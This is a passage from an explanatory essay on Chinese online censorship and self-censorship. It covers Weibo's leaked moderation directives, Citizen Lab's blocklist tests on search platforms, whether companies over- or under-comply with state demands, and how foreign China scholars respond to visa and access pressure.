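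A government-relations specialist at Sina, Weibo's parent company, acted as an intermediary between the government and the department. Government agencies sent him orders through messaging apps. These orders were usually clear and urgent, and named accounts to close or posts to delete. According to the former employee, even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts removed. The specialist also attended government meetings to study the "spirit" of other, larger meetings, and came back with what the former employee called very vague orders. He passed both kinds of orders to the department's managers, who wrote the instructions for the reviewers.

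Managers did much of the work of interpreting the rules. In January 2013 journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* discovered that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party, and protested on Weibo. A purported directive from the Central Propaganda Department told reporters and editors not to discuss the editorial on any public platform. On the same day Weibo's managers told reviewers to delete posts that attacked Guangdong province's propaganda chief or demanded his resignation, but to leave "ordinary negative posts" alone.

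Four days later, reviewers were told to stop most posts on the subject from being shared, and to hide the extreme ones from everyone except the people who wrote them. The entry ended with "Do not overkill." In another entry, reviewers were told not to be stricter than Tencent, a rival company. CPJ interprets this to mean that the authorities mostly decided which news to stop, while Weibo's managers chose how to stop it and tried not to drive users away.

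The managers also turned the ban on rumours into a short list of claims to look for, so reviewers did not need a definition of a rumour. After a clash between street vendors and security guards in Guangzhou in June 2011, the managers told reviewers to censor claims that the government had fired first or that a pregnant woman had died, and to spare official reports, calls for peace and requests for emergency help. Reviewers who were unsure about a post that had been forwarded many times had to ask their supervisors.

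*A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026) describes the routine of Liu Lipeng, who joined Weibo as a censor in 2011 and worked in an office in Tianjin. Each shift began with the day's directives. Software had already blocked posts with highly sensitive phrases, such as "Tiananmen massacre", and highlighted milder words, such as "government", for a person to check. Liu Lipeng read each flagged post and decided whether to delete it, hide it from searches, make it visible only to its author or ban the user.

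On average, each reviewer handled 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. That is long enough to recognise a forbidden claim but not to check whether it is true, and the directives did not require reviewers to check. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, one directive said to use only official figures for the death toll, avoid the causes and not "reflect or comment". Under such orders, any claim that departs from the official account in practice counts as a rumour.

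Even official figures can be censored. Batke and Edelson write in *Service-Level Censorship* that cremation statistics began to disappear from government websites and social media in 2023. The data had shown a huge jump in cremations after China abruptly ended its zero-COVID policy, contradicting the government's statements about the death toll.

Both accounts of Weibo come from former employees of one department in the early 2010s, so they may not be independent of each other. Sina would not verify the logs, but the dates and content of the *Southern Weekly* entries match the purported directive, which makes a forgery less likely. Censorship operations have grown since then. Weibo's department had about 150 people at the time of the logs, while a Chinese outlet reported in 2019 that ByteDance, which runs the video app Douyin, had more than 3,000 censors in a single city.

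### Why there is no complete official list

Government orders cover particular events and people, sometimes in great detail. In August 2023 the authorities told platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including its lyrics, merchandise and songs listed by title, but allowed posts that criticised the band to stay. Companies write and update their own blocklists for everything that no order covers.

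Batke and Edelson explain how a complete official list of forbidden words would weaken the censorship system. If the state published a list of 10,000 words, a company that blocked exactly those could defend itself when another word caused a scandal, and it would have no reason to look for that word beforehand. Without a list, the company answers for whatever it misses, so it has to search for new nicknames and euphemisms itself and may delete anything borderline.

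Users constantly invent such euphemisms. Some replaced the word for "government", *zhengfu*, with characters that sound the same but mean "totally rotten", until the censors banned those as well. A fixed list of banned words would soon be out of date, and users could consult it to see which words were still safe.

This reasoning explains the lack of a complete list better than the lack of a partial one, because the state could publish a minimum list and still hold companies responsible for everything else. Its private orders already work somewhat like this. In February 2011, after anonymous calls for a "Jasmine Revolution" in China, one order told companies to delete the phrase "A nice bunch of jasmine" and "related information". Social media sites blocked "Jasmine", "Egypt" and "Tunisia", although the order named neither country. The state may keep even a minimum list private because publishing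 one that included the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would remind people of an event it wants them to forget.

Link's four advantages of vagueness all concern individuals whom the state wants to frighten or arrest. Vagueness has a fifth advantage when the rules apply to companies, because uncertainty makes them search for banned content at their own expense. This does not prove that anyone designed the system for that purpose, since a regulator without the staff to keep a list of banned content up to date would also leave the job to the companies.

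Citizen Lab reports that many companies are reluctant to pay for their own lists of blocked words, which may need tens of thousands of entries, and instead use whatever lists are easily available. Software developers have taken lists with them when they changed jobs and put them into new products. A word that one company blocked out of caution can therefore reach others without any new order. Even so, two companies' lists overlap little on average, which is good evidence that no central list exists.

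### What Citizen Lab found on eight search platforms

Citizen Lab tested the search functions of eight platforms to learn what the blocklists contain. Three were the web search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing. The others were Weibo, Douyin, the video site Bilibili, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao and the online shop Jingdong.

An empty results page may mean that a platform has censored a search, or only that nothing matches it. To tell the two apart, the researchers used searches that should always return results. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the word they were testing. Millions of pages contain "microsoft", so an empty page meant that the test word had triggered a block. When they found a blocked text, they removed parts of it and searched again until they had isolated the combination of words responsible. They repeated each test twice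 over about three hours to rule out glitches.

The method also distinguishes hard censorship, where a search returns nothing, from soft censorship, where it returns results only from approved sources, such as state media or verified accounts. Under soft censorship, the user may not notice anything missing. To detect it on the search engines, the researchers limited their searches to microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be an approved source. If a search that should have found pages there returned none, the platform was showing results only from approved sites.

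The researchers first tested the names of 18,863 notable people from Wikipedia and found that at least one platform censored 1,054 of them, more than 1 in 18. They then tested 505,903 keywords from blocklists uncovered by earlier studies and found 60,774 distinct rules, each a word or a combination of words. They could not complete the keyword tests on Douyin because it blocked so much of the testing.

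Some rules show how companies applied the ban on rumours. Baidu returned no results for searches that combined "Canadian nationality", "Xi Jinping" and "eldest sister", a reference to rumours that Xi's sister holds a Canadian passport, so people using those terms to check whether the rumour was false would also have found nothing.

Other rules caught people by accident. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because the Chinese spelling of his name contains "Winnie", and people mock Xi by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh. Some entries don't serve the state, such as a pun on Jingdong's name, meaning "Dog East", that the company blocked. Batke and Edelson would call this content moderation, because they reserve "censorship" for removals that the government demands, formally or informally, under threat of real consequences.

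The number of rules is a poor measure of how much they block. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi, many of them aimed at specific insults. Bing had one, which covered every search containing the character, including searches for an actress named Xi Xue. To compare the rules' effects, Citizen Lab estimated how many web pages contained the words in each rule. By this measure, Bing restricted more political and religious material than Baidu, while Baidu restricted more material about sex, illicit goods and other crime. Sogou restricted the most overall of the three search engines, and Weibo the most of all the platforms compared.

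| Search engine | Names censored, out of 18,863 | Approved websites for soft-censored searches, out of 326 tested |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 219 | about 70 or about 300, depending on the search |
| Bing | 189 | 92 for every search |
| Sogou | 282 | 13 to 67, depending on the search |

Citizen Lab concludes that its findings cast doubt on the argument that a North American company would resist Chinese censorship better than a Chinese one. The comparison supports this conclusion for search in 2022 and 2023, but it does not show why Bing's political rules were so broad. Microsoft may have feared the regulator more than Baidu did, or it may have spent less effort on the Chinese market, since one crude rule takes much less work to maintain than 559 precise ones. The measure is also approximate because it counts web pages, not searches people make.

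The set of 60,774 rules is also incomplete, since testing words from old blocklists cannot reveal words that nobody had blocked before. From January 2023 the researchers also ran text from 16 news feeds through the platforms, and by 2 April they had found 4,438 further rules on Sogou alone. Some rules were clearly recent, such as Weibo's restriction on "Chinese spy balloon", since the United States had shot the balloon down only in February. The companies evidently update their lists within weeks of an event, and sometimes faster.

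### How the state checks

The authorities supervise companies' censorship. The 2020 provisions require platforms to write their own detailed rules, appoint a person in charge of content, submit to inspection and prepare annual reports. The Cyberspace Administration also runs a centre where the public can report posts, and officials have published the number of reports against each platform. Weibo received 53 million reports in 2021, more than any other company. In 2020, 61.7 per cent of the public's reports concerned pornography and 7.7 per cent concerned politics.

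According to Batke and Edelson, government purchasing records from 2020 show that the Cyberspace Administration hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a system that would test commercial platforms by posting illicit material on them and measuring their responses in real time. The records do not show how widely anyone used the system or what it found.

Whoever runs such a test has to choose the posts, and so has to decide what a platform should delete. Those choices form at least a partial list that the companies cannot see. The list resembles a clear internal rule, which would suggest that the published rules are vague on purpose. But the testers could avoid hard decisions by posting only blatant material, such as pornography.

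Periodic campaigns add pressure. ECNS's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration announced in May 2026 that authorities had penalised more than 98,000 accounts. Some had published news without naming a source, and others had failed to label staged scenes or AI-generated videos. The administration also urged platforms to carry out their own inspections. A duty to name a source or add a label is much clearer than a ban on rumours, because users can tell before posting whether they have complied.

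Platforms also have to report users to the authorities. In a 2021 study quoted by Batke and Edelson, Gallagher and Miller found that who posted something and how many people shared it mattered more for reporting than the topic, so a rumour with ten readers may escape notice.

### Keywords, machine learning and language models

Filters have become harder to evade. As late as 2015, replacing censored words with others that sounded like them kept a message online about three times longer, but by 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for such substitutes. By 2017 the messaging app WeChat was inspecting images, so users could no longer rely on putting forbidden text in a picture.

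Companies also filter content with machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following a written list. A censor at a major search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that AI blocked a lot of content before any person saw it. He and his front-line colleagues still each checked more than 10,000 items a day. He expected people to remain necessary, because machines could only handle obvious content. A study of 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work from 2015 to 2022 found no evidence that technical advances had much effect on hiring, but its data end before current language models came into wide use.

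Citizen Lab doubted in 2023, for a similar reason, that companies used machine learning to censor political content in real time. Politically sensitive subjects change from day to day, whereas pornography changes slowly and is easier to learn from examples. The only such filter it suspected was on Bing, and the four combinations that triggered it were mostly nonsense, including the word for "you" repeated several times beside an obscenity.

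Language models may weaken that argument, since they are better at judging what a sentence means. Companies already use automatic filters on their own chatbots, and at the software company Qihoo 360, human reviewers check conversations and update the blocklist. The revised Cybersecurity Law encourages using AI to manage cybersecurity.

A trained filter would make it harder to learn what a company actually blocks. Researchers can recover a keyword rule exactly, and a user whose post disappears can sometimes guess which word was responsible. A trained filter has no keyword list, so even the company that runs it may be unable to say why it blocked a post. If the company trained it on past deletions, the filter would probably also repeat the mistakes of reviewers who had 1.2 seconds for each post.

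## Do the companies delete more than the state asks?

Weibo's reviewers had about a second for each post, and their employer feared fines and closure, so one would expect them to delete more than the state asked. Outside researchers can track which posts disappear, but they seldom know which ones officials wanted removed. Much of the disagreement about Chinese platforms comes from researchers' different assumptions about what officials wanted.

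### Deletions that no rule required

A platform loses far more by missing a forbidden post than by deleting a harmless one. Someone whose harmless post disappears may complain or leave, but no regulator will close the site over it. In July 2009 users of Fanfou, China's earliest microblogging service, posted about riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and the authorities closed the service for 16 months, according to CPJ. They also shut most of its domestic competitors. *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, by Qin, Stromberg and Wu, describes a market that was almost empty until Sina launched Weibo that August. By 2010 Weibo had 50 million registered users.

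Filters also make mistakes. Suppose the authorities would want 1 post in 100 removed, and a keyword filter catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly stops 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, it stops 90 forbidden ones and 990 harmless ones, so about 92 per cent of the posts it stops are harmless. The amount of speech lost depends on whether staff then release the harmless posts.

For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites, comprising 97 leading blog platforms and the three main microblogs. Between April and July 2013 they submitted 1,200 handwritten posts and recorded which appeared, which disappeared later and which were never published. Sixty-six of the sites held at least some posts for review before publication. These sites held 40 per cent of all the posts submitted, and 63 per cent of the held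 posts never appeared. About a quarter of all the posts (0.40 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25) were therefore blocked before anyone could read them. Not all of these were blocked in error, because some concerned current protests and human censors would probably have deleted them anyway.

The filters were poorly targeted, though, and held posts about protests only slightly more often than posts about other news. If anything, they held praise of the government more often than criticism, although for most topics the difference was too small to be sure of. The researchers traced this to keywords. People who praised a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than people who attacked it, so the filters held more of the praise.

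To see where such filters come from, the researchers built a social media site inside China that nobody else could use. The forum software they installed reviewed no posts by default, but the site's operator could turn review on and set it by keyword, type of user and hour of the day. The state demanded results but let each site choose its method, so the companies are largely responsible for the filters' errors. People in the industry told the researchers they were unsure what the government required, especially at smaller sites with few official connections.

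Government sites held back the largest share of posts and private sites the smallest. King and colleagues attribute this to the penalties. A government employee who lets a protest spread can lose his job at once, whereas the state cannot usually fire a private company's staff and rarely closes a private site. Private sites also had the most users to lose, so the comparison does not separate the effect of fear from that of commercial interest.

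Human censors delete odd things too. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, and people rushed to buy it. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that censors deleted many posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the state. On a local site in Wenzhou, censors deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had founded a group with more than 400 members, even though the central government supported him.

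For *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, Ng (2015) tracked more than 36,000 posts on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, between June 2014 and March 2015. The posts came from public accounts, which work like blogs. He closely read 150 of the deleted posts and found that they included fake news, superstition and tabloid gossip, much of it apparently harmless.

Whether each of these deletions was excessive depends on the benchmark:

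| What companies stopped | Broadest reading of the written rules | Known punishments of companies | What the authorities seem to have wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of the anti-corruption policy | Exceeds | Exceeds | Exceeds |
| The salt rumour | Does not exceed | Unclear | Probably does not exceed, since it set off panic buying |
| Support for Chen Fei | Exceeds | Unclear | Exceeds Beijing's wishes, perhaps not the local government's |
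| Gossip on WeChat | Does not exceed | Probably exceeds | Fits the campaign against rumours at the time |
| Weibo searches for the violinist Wieniawski | Exceeds | Exceeds | Exceeds |

The clearest cases of over-compliance come from automated filters. Weibo's filter caught Wieniawski by accident, and nobody at the company or in Beijing had objected to him. Cases where a person made the decision are less clear, because an official may well have approved it.

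### Criticism that stayed online

The 2013 study is better known for its findings on what the censors did not delete. King and colleagues wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and then checked repeatedly which had been deleted. They covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts. The censors had deleted about 13 per cent, usually within a day.

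People post in bursts when something happens. The researchers found 87 bursts, identified the event behind each, and sorted the events into protests and similar events, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. Two coders working independently agreed on 86 of them. An event had collective-action potential, meaning posts about it could help people organise, if it involved crowds or protest offline, concerned someone who had organised protests before, or stirred the kind of nationalism that had led to protests.

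For each burst they compared the share of posts deleted during it with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points during events with collective-action potential, and fell by 1 point during bursts about policy and 4 points during bursts about other news. For three events with collective-action potential (the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts, whether the posts attacked or supported the state. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they deleted about 10 per cent, again regardless of opinion. One post that survived called the government of the city of Yulin shameless and greedy and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses, but censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's measures to protect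 people who lose their homes to demolition.

This method could not detect posts that filters had stopped before publication, which might have included most of the harsh criticism. The 2014 experiment could. The same writers produced posts for and against the government, on protests and on other news, using the same keywords, and the researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts. Writing about a protest raised the likelihood of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, while criticising the government made almost no difference. This held even for criticism of the president. When Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant in December 2013, the researchers collected 82,280 posts about it. The censors deleted an estimated 18 per cent of the critical posts and 14 per cent of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

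The companies deleted less than the written rules required. A ban on harming the nation's honour easily covers a rant about an entire city government, yet thousands of such posts stayed up.

It is hard to tell from King and colleagues' study whether companies deleted more than the government wanted. The study infers the government's wishes from the deletions, so by definition no company could go beyond them. King and colleagues suggest that leaders tolerate criticism because it tells them which local officials people hate, but they acknowledge having no evidence whether someone in government designed the pattern or it emerged from thousands of separate decisions. If the aim was to stop protest, deleting a tenth of the posts about food prices and the one-child policy looks like excess.

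Later work weakens the claim about protest more than the claim about criticism. Qin and colleagues analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found 2.5 million about protests and 382,000 about riots and clashes with the authorities. They downloaded some accounts daily and others only weekly, so the collection includes posts that censors later removed. Their keyword searches also pick up posts that merely mention a sit-in. The counts are compatible with an 80 per cent deletion rate, since the 2.5 million could be the surviving fifth of 12.5 million. Still, a great deal of sensitive material stayed online long enough to be copied, and Qin and colleagues could use it to predict protests a day ahead.

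Ng's WeChat data weaken the claim about criticism. Posts containing political keywords, especially ones about corruption, were more common among the deleted posts than among the rest, although King and colleagues had found little deletion on such subjects. His sample was not random, and it came from a different platform after a 2013 crackdown on prominent bloggers. Tencent may have been stricter than other companies, or the whole system may have tightened.

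### Orders that Weibo did not carry out

In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) used annotated documents leaked from inside Weibo to compare government directives with the company's response, so he did not have to infer the state's wishes from deletions. He found that Weibo had disobeyed 16 per cent of the directives. He attributes this mainly to Sina's worry about censoring more strictly than Tencent, which ran a competing microblog.

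Miller treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. The state wants sensitive posts deleted. Sina wants to avoid punishment, but it also wants people to keep posting because it earns money from their attention. When its interests conflict with the state's, Sina deletes less than the state asked. On this account, much of the criticism on Chinese platforms survives because companies are reluctant to lose business, and leaders need not have decided to tolerate it.

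The logs that CPJ obtained contain orders that fit this explanation, including the instruction not to be stricter than Tencent. Managers also preferred mild measures. They did not hide a post if stopping people from sharing it was enough, or close an account if suspending it was enough to cow its owner. But after an attack on a police station in Hotan, Xinjiang, in July 2011, managers told reviewers to censor posts about ethnic policy "resolutely" and warned that the police were watching.

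Miller's 16 per cent is a share of directives, so an order about one obscure account counts as much as an order about a riot. It covers a single company and measures only failure to delete. Weibo could have ignored one order in six and still removed millions of posts that no order mentioned. The finding shows that Weibo did not obey automatically, but not whether it deleted more or less than the state asked overall.

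Rival state agencies make the balance harder to strike. Miller argues that the fragmentation of the Chinese political system aggravates the principal-agent problem. To test this, he retrieved deleted posts from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts and measured how well the company's censors performed across a range of events. A plausible reason for such an effect is that no single agency sees everything Weibo has been told to do, so each has trouble telling whether the company is defying its orders or is just busy. A company that answers to several agencies can also delay complying with the weakest one.

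Answering to many authorities can also lead a platform to delete more, because each issues its own orders. Qin and colleagues point out that local politicians worried about their careers may suppress bad news that Beijing would tolerate or even welcome. The posts about Chen Fei may have disappeared for this reason, though nobody has produced an order to delete them. A platform that ignored such a politician's order would be under-complying even if Beijing did not object.

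### Competition as a brake

Sina's worry about Tencent makes sense only if users can leave and care about censorship. Qin and colleagues describe consumer demand as sensitive to censorship, and Ng gives some evidence for this. In 2013 the authorities detained hundreds of people over alleged online rumours, and prominent Weibo users posted about 20 per cent less between January and August. Bored users moved to WeChat, which seemed less censored. By mid-2014 WeChat had 438 million monthly users and Weibo had 157 million. WeChat also offered chat, payments and taxi bookings, so censorship explains only part of the move.

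CIMA's *In the Service of Power* (2017), a volume on how governments capture the media, reports that some observers expected competition for readers and advertisers in the 1990s to undermine official control of the Chinese press. The number of newspapers and magazines soared, but the government took measures to turn market forces to its own ends. CIMA describes similar competition online, where private firms try to attract satirists and dissenters after the government closes the platform they were using.

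The state can weaken this restraint by punishing competitors together. In March 2012, after rumours of a coup spread online, both Sina and Tencent had to suspend comments on their microblogs for three days. In January 2013, during the protest over *Southern Weekly*'s rewritten editorial, a Weibo manager wrote publicly that the company had "tried to resist and let the messages spread". According to Ng, he also admitted that the company had learned from the coup rumours not to let things go too far.

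### Which users the companies report

The state asks companies to report some users to the authorities as well as to delete posts. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) used government documents and leaked documents from a social media company to work out which users companies report, and found that the user's identity counted for more than the content of the post. They conclude that the state tolerates a good deal of open debate while it tries to co-opt, restrict or repress influential people outside the Party. One such person was the financial blogger Charles Xue, who had 12 million followers on Weibo. The police arrested him in August 2013 and made him confess to spreading unverified posts.

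If Gallagher and Miller are right, a count of deleted posts leaves out much of what the authorities care about. A platform could do more than the state asks by removing a thousand complaints from unknown users, and still do less than it asks by overlooking one popular critic. However, their documents come from the company, so they partly reflect its staff's beliefs about which users the state wanted to hear about.

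### Since the controls tightened

Most of this evidence dates from 2009 to 2015, and the Cyberspace Administration has since gained much wider powers. Cader warns in *Research on Chinese Social Media Censorship as Contemporary Archaeology* that studies of Weibo are tied to the platform's peak years, because users moved elsewhere and censorship became more sophisticated.

Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, provide one of the few long records that extend beyond those years. They collected 11 million public cases from 2012 to 2021 in which Weibo users had reported one another for offences such as abuse and false information. At first, juries of ordinary users decided some of these cases. Weibo suspended the juries in 2014, as the Cyberspace Administration was gaining power, and gave users a smaller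 role when it revived them in 2021. The company imposed harsher penalties in cases about socially sensitive issues than for common misbehaviour, which is what a cautious company would do. But it dismissed a growing share of complaints about false information.

Neither finding shows whether Weibo now does more than the state asks. The cases leave out posts that the state forbids outright, because Weibo deletes those itself without involving users. Weibo could also have become stricter without over-complying, if the state has become stricter too. In a review of research on information control, Talgatova (2026) writes that the field still has to catch up with algorithmic moderation.

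Official enforcement cases are more recent, but they cover only companies that did too little, because regulators do not announce penalties for deleting too much. In September 2025, regulators punished the news app Toutiao over the content of its trending list, which showed that even a large platform under heavy pressure can fall short of the state's demands.

### When companies do too much and when too little

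The evidence fits a simple calculation. Suppose a platform has 10,000 doubtful posts about a scandal, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a fine of 1 million yuan. The expected cost of leaving them all up is 1 million yuan. If deleting them would drive 30,000 users, each worth 50 yuan, to a more relaxed competitor, the company would lose 1.5 million yuan, so it leaves the posts up. If the competitor is equally strict, perhaps only 2,000 users leave, at a cost of 100,000 yuan, and the company deletes the posts. If the fine is 10 million yuan, the maximum for this offence under the revised Cybersecurity Law, the expected cost of leaving the posts up rises to 10 million yuan, and the company deletes them whether or not the competitor is equally strict.

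Higher fines should therefore push companies towards over-compliance even where competition is strong, and competition should matter most when the likely penalty is small. In the early 2010s, Weibo had a strong competitor and users who cared what they could read, and it ignored one order in six. Bing may have chosen a single broad rule for Xi's name because it had less to lose by annoying Chinese users.

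Vague orders let a company delete either more or less than the state wants. If an order names a post, the company knows exactly what to delete, and the agency can easily check that it did. General guidance about the "spirit" of a meeting leaves managers to decide how far to go. Managers at Weibo sometimes protected their traffic by deleting less, while a small site with no contacts in government has more reason to block anything that looks risky.

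Companies may not follow even clear instructions if doing so would lose them too many users. In March 2012 the authorities ordered microblogs to make users reveal their real identities to the company. Three years later, according to Qin and colleagues, the platforms had not fully complied.

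## Scholars abroad who study China

Scholars who study China from universities abroad are mostly out of reach of the regulators who can fine or close a platform, and they have far less to lose than scholars employed in mainland China. But many of them need a visa, access to archives, and people in China who will talk to them, and Chinese officials can deny them all of these without giving a reason.

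### Incidents and impressions

Greitens and Truex (2019), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, published the first systematic figures on how often Chinese authorities interfere with foreign research. They compiled a list of social scientists from members of the Association for Asian Studies, speakers at recent conferences, authors in *The China Quarterly*, researchers at major think tanks and a crowdsourced list of female China experts. In May 2018 they invited 1,967 people to take an online survey, and 562 (28.6 per cent) completed it.

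The list covered only North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents worked in the United States, and two-thirds were political scientists or historians. Greitens and Truex acknowledge that they probably missed some early-career scholars and that their sources favoured people who work in English. They did not survey scholars in mainland China for reasons of sensitivity. Their method would also tend to miss anyone who had already given up studying China.

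About 9 per cent of respondents, or 51 people, said the authorities had "invited them to tea" in the past ten years. These interviews ranged from regular lunches with local police to questioning at a police station. About 5 per cent had had trouble getting a visa. Officials had formally refused a request in only six cases, and more often the visa never came. Twelve respondents believed that China had blacklisted them, and 14 reported temporary detention or physical intimidation. Access to archives was the most common problem. Among scholars who used archives, 26 per cent had been unable to see an archive or some of its holdings, and among historians the figure was 41 per cent. Still, 57 per cent of respondents reported no incidents.

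These figures depend on who answered. Scholars who had been in trouble may have been more eager to take part, or more afraid to. If none of the 1,405 people who did not answer had ever had tea with the authorities, the true rate for everyone on the list would be 2.6 per cent.

Far more scholars thought their work was sensitive than had run into trouble over it. Fifty-three per cent considered their research "somewhat sensitive" and another 14 per cent "very sensitive", a total of 67 per cent, but 68 per cent had never had any direct indication of this from the Chinese government. At least 35 per cent of respondents must therefore have believed their work was sensitive without any such indication.

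They were not necessarily wrong, because Chinese officials usually give such warnings indirectly. Twelve per cent of respondents said that someone had contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about their research. Archivists who withheld documents seldom called them sensitive and instead said that staff were digitising them. One respondent who studied the nineteenth century met resistance at provincial and county archives but could not tell whether the archivists objected to the topic, to foreigners in general or to the extra work. Greitens and Truex conclude that control parables, the cautionary stories that circulate among Chinese journalists and lawyers, also influence scholars abroad.

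### Adjusted and abandoned projects

Nearly half of the respondents (48.9 per cent) had described a project differently while in China, 23.7 per cent had shifted a project's focus to something less sensitive, and 15.5 per cent had decided not to pursue a project. Only 1.6 per cent had published anonymously. Anthropologists, who depend on long stays and personal contacts, were the most likely to have decided not to pursue a project, at 27.9 per cent. Historians were the least likely, at 8.2 per cent, even though archives had often denied them access. This may be because a historian who cannot see one set of files can often use another.

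More respondents gave up a project (15.5 per cent) than had visa trouble (5 per cent), but this does not show that scholars over-complied. Respondents reported precautions from their whole careers but incidents from only the past ten years. More importantly, caution may have kept the incidents rare.

Imagine 100 scholars, of whom 15 drop a risky project and 85 carry on with safer work. If 5 per cent of the 85 get into trouble, a survey will record about 4 incidents. Perhaps 10 of the 15 would have lost their visas if they had gone ahead, so most of them were sensible to stop. Or perhaps only 1 would have, and the other 14 gave up their projects unnecessarily. The survey would record 15 abandoned projects and about 4 incidents in either case.

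The experiences of scholars who pursued risky topics offer some evidence of what the authorities actually enforce. Scholars who had visa trouble were disproportionately likely to study ethnicity, religion or human rights, but many others studied these subjects without incident. Some scholars who studied the environment or gender also had trouble. The notorious topics therefore carried a real risk, but trouble was far from certain. This doesn't settle whether scholars who dropped such topics over-complied, because those who went ahead may have been unusually well connected or careful.

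The 48.9 per cent is an even weaker measure of lost research. A scholar who tells a county official that she studies "local governance" and then publishes a book about protest has withheld nothing from her readers. Readers may lose more when a scholar changes a project's focus, depending on what she leaves out. The number of abandoned projects comes closest to measuring research that nobody did, though some scholars presumably did equally good work on something else.

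Some respondents thought that the pressure had the opposite effect. They said that sensitive topics attract researchers, because a government's wish to hide something suggests that it matters, and that parts of the field treat being blacklisted as an honour. Another respondent pointed out that published work is flawed evidence, because although many articles are very critical of China, nobody can count the ones that authors never submitted.

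### Link and the blacklist

Perry Link has not been able to get a Chinese visa since 1996, and no official has told him why. *The Long Shadow of Chinese Blacklists on American Academe* (Link, 2013) describes how this affects other people. Link writes that younger scholars often ask him how to avoid ending up like him, and he cannot tell them because he does not know what he did.

In *Life On a Blacklist*, Link (2025) describes several reasons his friends have suggested for his blacklisting. The day after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, he drove the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi to the American embassy. In 1994 he became the nominal chair of a group that helped refugees from the crackdown. That year the United States also stopped using trade to press China on human rights, so Beijing may have felt free to punish him for something older. A young scholar who believed the first explanation would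 learn to avoid dissidents during crises, and one who believed the second would learn not to lend her name to exile groups.

One of the people who came to Link was a Princeton undergraduate who had won a summer internship at Human Rights Watch. A few days later she heard about the blacklist and asked him if she should still go. He told her that she should and that it would not harm her future, but she turned the internship down because she might want a career involving China.

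Link thinks the student was far too fearful. He is probably right about the limit China enforces, since nothing in his account suggests that it has barred anyone over a student internship. But he could not say what had put him on the list, so she had little reason to rely on his assurance. She was also weighing a summer job against a career. If she valued the career 200 times as much as the internship, a 1 in 200 risk to the career would have been enough to justify her decision. If she made a mistake, it was about the size of the risk, which the Chinese state had given her no way to estimate.

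In the late 1990s a doctoral student at Princeton wanted to write his dissertation on Chinese democracy. His advisers in the politics department warned him that he could lose access to China if he did, and he chose another topic, though no Chinese official had any part in the decision. Perry Link, a China scholar at Princeton, wanted to encourage him to return to the first topic but felt that he could not in good conscience do so.

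The blacklist seems to be short. In 2002 Link wrote to China's premier, Zhu Rongji, through an intermediary, who later described the reply to him by telephone. As Link remembers the call, Zhu favoured letting him in and the foreign ministry had no objection, but the Ministry of State Security refused to admit "Link and the 17 others". The story is second-hand, but it is consistent with the 2018 survey, in which 12 respondents believed they were on such a list. It also supports the view that divisions within the Chinese state make the limit unclear, since even the premier's support did not get Link admitted.

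Link has found that being on the blacklist makes him freer. In 2015 the Dalai Lama wanted to meet a group of American China scholars. Hosting the meeting meant risking the blacklist, and Link agreed to do it because he was already on it. Greitens and Truex suspect that a limited visa refusal may restrain a scholar more than a long ban, because someone who still hopes to return has a reason to stay cautious. If so, a state that wanted to keep foreign scholars quiet would do best to bar a few and let the rest keep hoping for access.

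Link's stories are a biased sample, because worried people are the ones who seek his advice. They are better evidence of how fear of the blacklist spreads than of how many people it affects.

### Careerism, protection and discretion

About 70 per cent of the respondents in 2018 agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field, and 7 per cent disagreed. They differed on what counted as self-censorship and why people did it. Critics of the field usually allege that scholars soften their views to keep their visas and the careers that depend on them.

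Some of Link's cases fit that charge. A distinguished historian declined to discuss Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, on an American television news programme because she wanted to keep her research access. Link also describes a code in which scholars say "cross-strait relations" to avoid the phrase "Taiwan independence" and call the 1989 massacre an "incident". He thinks the code does little harm among specialists, who know what it stands for, but students and television viewers don't and may conclude that Taiwanese independence is hardly an issue. Link therefore thinks tenured professors who use the code in public break a bargain, since society gives them secure jobs so that they can say what they think.

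Protecting other people is a different motive, and many respondents considered it a duty. If an interview causes trouble, the foreign scholar may lose a visa, but the interviewee still lives in China. One respondent had stopped trying to do fieldwork in Xinjiang because it could endanger informants, and asked, "Is this self-censorship?" Others had relatives in China. "If you're like me, with family in China, there's really no choice," one wrote.

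Respondents also distinguished research from public comment. They all objected to changing a finding to please Beijing, but many thought a scholar was free to decide whether to write opinion pieces, especially on subjects outside her expertise. An economist may decline to comment on Tibet simply because she knows little about it.
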